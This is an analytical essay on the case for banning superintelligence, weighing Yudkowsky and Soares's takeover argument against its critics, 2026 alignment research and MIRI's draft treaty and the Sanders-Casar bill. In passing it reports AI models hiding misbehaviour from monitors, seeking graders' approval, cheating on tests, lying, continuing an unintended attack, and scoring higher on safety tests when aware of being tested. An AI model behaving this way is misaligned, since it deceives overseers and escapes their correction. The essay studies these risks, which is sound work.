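In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that the burden of proof falls on those who claim people can control a superintelligence. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, he says, and nobody has shown that this one is.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car told to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them. Yampolskiy argues that none of these can guarantee both safety and human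 control. An explicitly controlled machine cannot obey the order "Disobey!" without disobeying it. Under delegated control, the machine is in charge. Implicit and aligned control are compromises that guarantee neither safety nor human control.

The paradox is weaker than it looks, because no perfectly obedient agent, including a human soldier, could follow a contradictory order, and developers could accept a machine that ignored such orders. Yampolskiy's point about malicious users is stronger. A system that obeys everyone will obey criminals, and making it refuse them takes some control away from its other users. But people accept similar trade-offs with other powerful tools.

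His conclusion depends mostly on his standard of 100% safety. He accepts that safer AI is possible, and even that some balance of capability and control might leave only a limited risk. But he holds that where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to accept, since a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is plainly better than a 50% chance. Someone could therefore agree that perfect safety is unattainable and still not know whether to support a ban.

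The best-known advocates of a ban do not claim that alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he was not arguing that anything was "impossible in principle". He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and Nate Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) set out their reasoning, and MIRI's *The Problem* gives a similar argument.

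The argument begins with how developers make AI systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "grown, not crafted". An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Engineers understand this process but cannot tell from the finished weights what the model will do, much as parents cannot predict a child's character from its DNA.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce systems that pursue goals. Companies want AI that can finish long tasks even when something goes wrong, and training for this rewards persistence. During a test that involved breaking into computers, OpenAI's o1 model found that the testers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so it found another way in and started the server itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a system "wants" to succeed only in the sense that a chess program wants to win, so their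 argument does not require it to have feelings.

They then argue that these goals will not be the ones the developers intended, because training can reward only behaviour, not the motives behind it. Their main analogy is evolution. Early humans who liked sugar got more energy and had more children, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that changes in technology turned a small mismatch between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might find, once it had enough power, that drugging them was the easiest way to win that approval.

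A system with the wrong goal would come into conflict with people. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources, so anyone who might switch it off or retrain it is an obstacle. MIRI thinks people would lose, and suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans and never sleep.

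The last step in the argument is that developers could not correct their mistakes. Engineers usually improve a technology by watching it fail. They can safely test an AI that is too weak to take over, but a weak system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is stronger. The first real test would therefore be the first system able to take over, and if it failed, nobody would be left to try again. The book compares the task to building space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch, and nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than their operators can react. The task also resembles computer security, in which an intelligent attacker looks for the one case the defenders missed.

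MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They want development to stop at least until there is a scientific consensus that it can continue safely.

### Where the critics disagree

Kraus objects to the comparison with evolution, because evolution had no engineer to pause it, test the results and make changes. This is a real difference, but engineers can correct only what they can detect. Großmann cites experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), who monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They found that training models against the monitor could teach them to hide the misbehaviour.

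In a September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier argues that AI models learn from human writing and have so far gone wrong in familiar ways, such as flattering their users. She also notes that Yudkowsky had already reached his conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. He may have had good arguments both times, but his conclusion then cannot depend on AI being "grown". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by critics at the AI company Mechanize, objects that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

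In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson summarises the core argument as the claim that nobody can predict what goals an AI will have long after its training. Unpredictable goals need not be lethal, so the argument also needs the premise that nearly all possible goals would be bad for people. MIRI defends this premise by comparing the possible outcomes to lottery tickets, most of which lose. The comparison would be convincing if training picked goals at random, but training narrows the range of goals, and the disagreement is about how much.

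The claim that there will be only one try is the most important and the most disputed. Collier thinks the claim requires AI to jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it, which the book hardly tries to show. Yudkowsky denies that his case depends on this. He has a point, because even with gradual progress some system will be the first able to take over. But if its predecessor was only slightly weaker, developers would already have observed a very similar system. Gradual progress therefore makes earlier tests more informative, though a system could still behave differently once it had a real opportunity to take over.

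Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment alone would be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Researchers have since begun to test how much AI can contribute to the research.

### How well alignment works in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to users who try to get around safety rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark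 the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

This is good evidence that AI can do useful alignment work without being dangerously clever. But public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, so people could easily tell which methods had worked. Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about failures that no benchmark detects. An improvement that still holds in a model 4.7 times as large is encouraging, but a superintelligence would differ from these models in much more than size.

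*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) examines whether training teaches models to please whoever grades them. A model that adopts a style of code after learning that its grader likes it may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users want the same thing. To separate these explanations, the researchers used synthetic documents to teach each model that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. They compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and the later versions sided more with the grader.

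That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, since the models learned to pursue a stand-in for what people wanted. But it is an ordinary kind of stand-in, which people also pursue when they study only to pass an exam. The experiment also doesn't show how much of this safety training would have corrected.

AI agents have also misbehaved outside experiments. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that their developers did not intend the attack but continued with it. One said it did so because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. The problem was not that the agents misunderstood their instructions, though one incident is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

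Researchers at the companies are more hopeful, though none of those quoted here thinks the work is finished. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, notes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that earlier models misbehaved: Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and o3 often lied. He still thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. In 2023 he had put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10% and 90%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" in an essay called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt believes that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Even this optimistic estimate is a higher risk of catastrophe than most people would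 accept from any other technology.

Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 carries particular weight because he invented the widely used alignment method of training models on human feedback and had just joined OpenAI's board. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and no individual would have any more chance of stopping them than of stopping the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

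In an interview, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves. Several approaches together could have better odds. If three each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. But they would probably fail for similar reasons, and developers would still have to know which one had worked.

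These are the opinions of a few prominent people and not a survey, so they do not show what most researchers believe.

### Lasers, mines or cloning

Of the three technologies, superintelligence is least like a blinding laser. Its makers don't intend it to hurt anyone and would much prefer a harmless version. If Yampolskiy were right, nobody could separate the harm from the technology, as with the laser. MIRI comes close to this position when it says that the machinery that makes a superintelligence work would also make it dangerous. But MIRI also expects that safe designs exist in principle, whereas a weapon designed to blind could have no harmless version.

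The AI systems of 2026 are more like self-destructing mines. Their safeguards do well in tests and sometimes fail in use, and people disagree about how much failure to tolerate. Unlike a mine, however, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about testing can inflate a model's scores.

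Superintelligence most resembles cloning, because the techniques for making it safe are immature and nobody knows how quickly they will improve. Alignment researchers practise on small models, as cloning researchers practised on mice and monkeys. Cloning has improved slowly, but alignment may progress faster, partly because AI can now do some of the research. However, a failed cloning attempt is obvious, whereas a badly aligned superintelligence might appear to work perfectly until it was too late to correct it.

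Großmann also suggests that alignment might succeed without removing the harm, because systems that each behave well may behave badly together. He cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who built teams from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its AI. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann's point resembles the objection that a mine with a perfect timer is still indiscriminate until it destroys itself. He wants governments to invest in making institutions more resilient, but does not conclude that they should ban the technology. He also criticises MIRI for treating alignment as something researchers can solve once and for all.

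### The missing reliability standard

Both sides in the dispute over self-destructing mines could argue about numbers, because deminers worked to a standard of 99.6% and a clearance company counted duds in Kuwait. Nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for superintelligence, and it is not obvious what it should measure. A failure rate per answer makes sense for a chatbot. If one answer in a million went wrong and the chatbot gave a billion answers a day, it would fail 1,000 times a day, but most of those failures would do little damage. A figure for takeover risk would need to measure the chance that any system ever succeeds. If developers built 100 superintelligent systems and each had an independent 1% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

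If governments did agree to tolerate a risk of one in 10,000 for each system, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system met this standard. The Pentagon could run more than twice as many on its mines because a failed test left only a live mine on a proving ground. A realistic trial of a superintelligence would have to give it a real chance to take over, and MIRI points out that nobody can safely run such a trial even once. Developers can use simulations, but then they have to assume that the system would behave the same way when the opportunity was real, much as the Pentagon assumed that its mines would work in the field as they had in tests.

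Without such trials, nobody can be justifiably confident that alignment will work. The good behaviour of today's models and the results of Chen and colleagues are evidence about systems that could not have taken over. Leike may be right that the problem is solvable, but he has no test results from systems capable of taking over.

The same gap undermines the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares, because their estimate comes from a chain of arguments, not an observed failure rate. If a conclusion depends on six independent steps and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 53%. They could reply that their steps support one another and that many different routes lead to disaster, but how much this raises the probability of their conclusion is also a matter of judgement.

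Their confidence also affects whether they expect governments to accept a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the evidence points to almost certain death, so they expect governments to hold back. Greenblatt's 7%, which assumes a determined international effort, is much closer to the gamble they say a reckless government might take.

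Without trials, nobody can yet give policymakers good evidence that alignment will work on a superintelligence. Leike, Hubinger and Christiano, who have all worked on the problem inside AI companies, agree that it is unsolved. There is therefore good support for the claim that superintelligence has no credible fix today, but not for the claim that it never will.

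## What the proposed bans on superintelligence would prohibit and how they would be enforced

Negotiators in Vienna in 1995 could read a Chinese company's sales leaflet for a blinding laser. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so people who want to ban it must describe it without an example and decide how close to it developers may come. A public statement of October 2025 does not resolve this problem. A draft treaty from MIRI addresses it mainly by limiting the computing power developers may use, while a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 relies more on describing what a forbidden system could do.

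### A moratorium with two conditions

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed the October 2025 statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The ban would end when both conditions were met, so it is a moratorium with no fixed end date.

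The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. Scientific consensus could mean a vote of the national academies, a survey of AI researchers or the absence of prominent dissenters, and these measures could produce different results. The researchers who know the most capable systems best often work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban. Public support is no easier to define. A poll in one country would be simple to arrange, but a superintelligence built there would also affect people everywhere else.

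The American panel that studied cloning in 2002 set a similar pair of conditions, but it was advising one legislature and proposed a review within five years. Without someone to decide whether the conditions are met, or a date for review, a superintelligence ban would stay in place indefinitely. Many signatories would probably be content with that. Vague conditions make a statement easier to sign, but a treaty needs more definite ones.

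Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years, experts agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. Governments might also require a single, internationally monitored project to do the work. The halt could last decades. Under this plan, the United States and China would have to agree before relaxing the rules, so either could keep the ban in force.

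### The treaty's limits on training

MIRI has published two versions of its treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book online, and its drafters admit that they are not policymakers or experts in international law. This version would create an International Superintelligence Agency overseen by a council of 15 states that decides mostly by majority, an arrangement that resembles existing UN bodies. The version by Scher and colleagues gives control to a council that at first has only two members, the United States and China, which build the most advanced AI. Each has a veto.

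Both versions define superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the treaty limits the computation used to train a model, which they can estimate in advance. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The treaty distinguishes training a new model from post-training, which means further training of an existing one.

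| Total FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | The treaty requires no permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The treaty requires advance reporting and allows monitoring |
| Above 10²³, post-training | The treaty forbids it |
| Above 10²⁴, any training | The treaty forbids it |
| 10²⁵ or more | The Sanders and Casar bill would pause development |

The treaty's upper limit on training computation is lower than what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with as much computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

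A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data. In the online version, the developer may start training if the agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period. Scher and colleagues instead require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and allow only methods from an approved list. This gives each government a veto over training runs of this size in the other country. Both versions allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

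MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes computing limits as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. Such a limit will stop some harmless models and miss a dangerous one trained efficiently enough to stay under it, so it has to be adjusted. The review mentions a rival draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil under which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the limit.

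### How far sixteen chips could get

Limits on training would not work if people could train in secret, so the treaty would also control chips. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Smaller sets could stay in private hands without monitoring.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest set of chips the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision format that suits AI training, so 16 of them manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ if they spend half their time on useful work. The table applies the same assumptions to other limits and to larger hidden sites.

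| Number of H100s | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The limit of 16 chips works fairly well against training a new model from scratch, because two years is a long time to run a secret project on old hardware. It works less well against post-training, since the owner of 16 chips could download an existing model and reach the forbidden amount of further training in 73 days without possessing anything the treaty requires them to declare. The danger depends on the model, and downloadable models are now much more capable than they were when MIRI chose these numbers.

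Using several small sets at once would shorten the time. Ten sets of 16 chips, costing about $5 million in total at 2025 prices, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if they could work together without losing speed. This would be illegal, because the treaty counts chips that work together as one set, wherever they are. But it would be harder to detect, because inspectors would have to find ten small rooms instead of one data centre.

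Better algorithms would weaken the limit further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, 16 chips could train a model in about 81 days that is as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP. A single advance can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, may have done by a factor of seven. The drafters therefore concluded that a treaty controlling only hardware would not last and that it would also have to restrict research.

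### Research, inspections and force

The treaty would restrict work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and how to manufacture them, training spread across many sites or home computers, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. Its administrators would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Inspectors might interview people who used to do such work, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside some organisations.

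Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend these as necessary. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes monitoring them practical. An obvious objection is that a government might abuse its powers to follow scientists and control computers. They reply that, without a ban, a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This comparison is fair if one thinks alignment could succeed. If it fails, as MIRI expects, those people would not control the superintelligence either, and the stronger argument for surveillance is that it might prevent extinction.

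Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find its larger sets of chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, though some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their destination, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

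A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. Under the online version, a majority of the council would have to approve the inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council raised the limit. In the other version, the two-member council normally acts by consensus, so each of the two countries could block an inspection of its own territory unless governments made an exception for inspections. People who report violations would be protected from retaliation and could claim asylum abroad.

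The penalties range from sanctions and visa bans to what the online version calls "Protective Actions". If there were credible evidence that a country was building or about to build a superintelligence, a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, but the council would review it only after it had begun. Members could also attack countries that never joined. The claimed legal basis is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

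Leaving MIRI's proposed treaty would take 12 months, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its larger sets of chips and its most important chip-making equipment. By contrast, the five states that left the Ottawa Convention could make mines as soon as they had left. MIRI's terms would remove most of the advantage of leaving, and would still permit an attack on a former member that tried to build a superintelligence. This threat might be believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China could mean war between nuclear powers, which other members might consider a more immediate danger than the violation.

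### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the plan as first announced. That plan would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.

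The sponsors changed the two-part definition of superintelligence during September. In the summary, a superintelligence is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The first wording would therefore also have banned systems that only matched human performance.

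The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times MIRI's limit, so a new model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal under the treaty but too small for the pause. The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. This part of the bill is also a moratorium, but a government could end it by hiring people and publishing rules, whether or not researchers had made any progress on alignment.

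Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the proposal would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as only a warning sign to watch for. Whether such abilities are banned or only monitored matters because a ban on any system able to deceive people would cover chatbots already in use. OpenAI's o3, for example, often lied.

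Legislators in Britain are also considering a ban. On 8 September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both countries that would ban superintelligence, linking them to growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control.

### Applying the definition to today's models

The Remote Labor Index shows how hard it would be to apply the bill's main definition. It measures how often AI agents given real freelance projects produce work at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

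Fable seems to be legal under the wording of 23 September, which would ban only systems that beat people in most tasks. Fable succeeded on 41.3% of the index's projects, and because the index counts draws as successes, the share on which it did better than the professional may be lower. Under the wording of 3 September, a prosecutor could argue that matching professionals on two-fifths of a varied set of projects is already human performance "across a broad range", though a defence lawyer could reply that Fable failed at most of them.

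The answer also depends on which people the model must beat. The index compares models with paid specialists, whereas the sponsors' summary refers only to human performance. Most people could not complete a professional animation or architectural drawing, so a model that loses to specialists on most projects might still beat an average adult on most of them. Counting domains instead of tasks could also change the answer, since the result would then depend on how finely human work is divided into domains.

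OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If the model does qualify, OpenAI may have released a system that the first wording would have banned, even though the model failed about four-fifths of the index's projects.

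Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would forbid. This is a good objection to a broad ban on precursor traits and to the wording of 3 September, but a weaker one to a ban limited to systems that beat people in most tasks. Supporters could reply that regulators often define a law's general terms, and that the proposed department could choose tests and cutoff scores. But a developer facing 20 years in prison needs to know the rule before training begins. Scores on the index rose by nearly 39 percentage points in about a year, so a model could cross the legal limit during training.

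Protocol IV avoided this difficulty by defining the banned weapons by what they were designed to do. That test would not help with superintelligence, because the danger does not depend on anyone intending it. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is much clearer, but it applies to the computation used to train a system rather than to what the system can do.

### Finding the hidden chips

Whether governments could enforce such limits depends on which chips they can find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, keeping track of new chips, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. Most proposals concentrate on the first job. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the job most likely to fail as the computing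 power needed for a dangerous system falls.

They consider the first two manageable because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building and very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that controlled those firms' sales could track almost every new AI chip.

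Existing chips are harder to locate. Epoch AI, a research group, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Intelligence agencies could do much better than a small group using public sources, but if they missed only 1% of the stock, about 200,000 chips would remain hidden.

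Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with more than about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment. A site just below that size could complete a forbidden 10²⁴-FLOP training run in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether governments could find 1,000 chips in one place, and that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They would rely on sales records, police powers, interviews with technicians and informers. These methods can work in a country whose government wants to find the chips, but they are much less reliable if the government is hiding them.

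This difficulty is also a reason to act early. Scher and colleagues think large secret government facilities probably did not exist in 2025, and that each year of delay leaves more chips to find. Critics can accept both points and still doubt that a treaty signed now would remain enforceable for the decades MIRI has in mind.

### The precedents the drafters chose

MIRI's drafters mostly drew on nuclear and chemical treaties rather than the humanitarian bans on mines and lasers. They modelled the preamble on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. They cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits. Countries have sometimes agreed to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap warships, and the START treaty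 of 1991 required the superpowers to give up thousands of warheads.

Under the first article of their proposed treaty, Scher and colleagues cite the ban on blinding lasers, Protocol IV, as an example of governments preventing a dangerous new technology. But they note that it was not designed to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They want a stronger rule because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal. For the same reason, the Ottawa Convention, which depends on members' own reports, would be a poor model for their inspections.

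The nuclear precedent does not meet Scher and colleagues' standard either. They acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Most people would call a treaty with 191 parties and four such failures a success, but MIRI's treaty is meant to allow none. Scher and colleagues sensibly say that precedent shows a plan can be put into practice, "not that it will be effective".

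### China, Washington and the United Nations

The most common political objection to a ban is that a country that stops alone will be overtaken. Some people who worry about AI share this objection, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of some years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

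MIRI's estimates support part of this objection. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before others caught up. Casar told reporters that some people in the tech industry opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement, and replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address what would happen if China continued. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls.

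The treaty answers the objection more directly by binding both countries from the start. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead and might expose secrets to foreign inspectors. They believe the two governments would accept this if they understood the danger, since neither would gain from a superintelligence that killed everyone. Taiwan is a further complication because the treaty has to cover its chip factories, but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

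President Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. According to Roll Call, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and told the delegates that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington the same week. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

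Some of the industry's leaders wanted more government action than Trump did, though not necessarily a ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that, on the day the bill appeared, tech chief executives were urging the United Nations to act. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI disagreed with Trump over oversight. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill itself, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti nevertheless considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

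Trump later softened his language a little. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Scher and colleagues had written a year earlier that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The guardrails Trump described might allow those first steps, but not a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors refuse permission for American training runs.

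## Whether the precedents justify moving effort from alignment to prohibition

The landmine ban does not by itself show that people who work on alignment should work on banning superintelligence instead. The full argument has six premises.

1. Before each of the three bans, an influential body judged that no technical fix would make the technology acceptable.
2. That judgement helped bring about the bans, and the bans have worked.
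3. Superintelligence has no credible fix either.
4. Superintelligence resembles the three technologies in the ways that made them possible to ban.
5. A ban on superintelligence would hold well enough to prevent a catastrophe.
6. Effort that now goes into alignment would do more good if it went into winning and enforcing a ban.

History supports premise 1, although both American panels on cloning thought the procedure might one day become safe. Premise 2 is partly true. The judgement that a technology could not be made safe or humane influenced the mine and laser bans, but it did not put mines or cloning on the agenda. Five states have also now left the Ottawa Convention. Premise 3 is true today but may not stay true. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a ban is unworkable or that alignment researchers should continue their work.

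### How superintelligence compares with the three technologies

| Feature | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Reproductive cloning | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to whoever keeps it | Modest and disputed | Small | Very small | Enormous, if its makers can control it |
| Substitutes | Sensors, drones, other obstacles | Dazzlers, ordinary weapons | Fertility treatment | Existing AI, for some purposes |
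| Visible victims before the ban | Thousands a year | Almost none | None | None |
| Clarity of the line | Simple rule, complicated definitions | Clear purpose, hard to prove | Clear: no cloned embryo in a womb | Unclear, so MIRI's draft limits computing power |
| Civilian uses | None | None for the weapon, many for other lasers | Almost none | Many industries use the AI that leads to it |
| Number of makers | More than 50 countries, and anyone with a garage | A few countries | Any capable fertility clinic | A few companies, which depend on about three chip factories |
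| What the ban covers | Use, development, production, stocks, transfer | Use and transfer | Starting a pregnancy, but not animal research | Development, because a ban on use would come too late |

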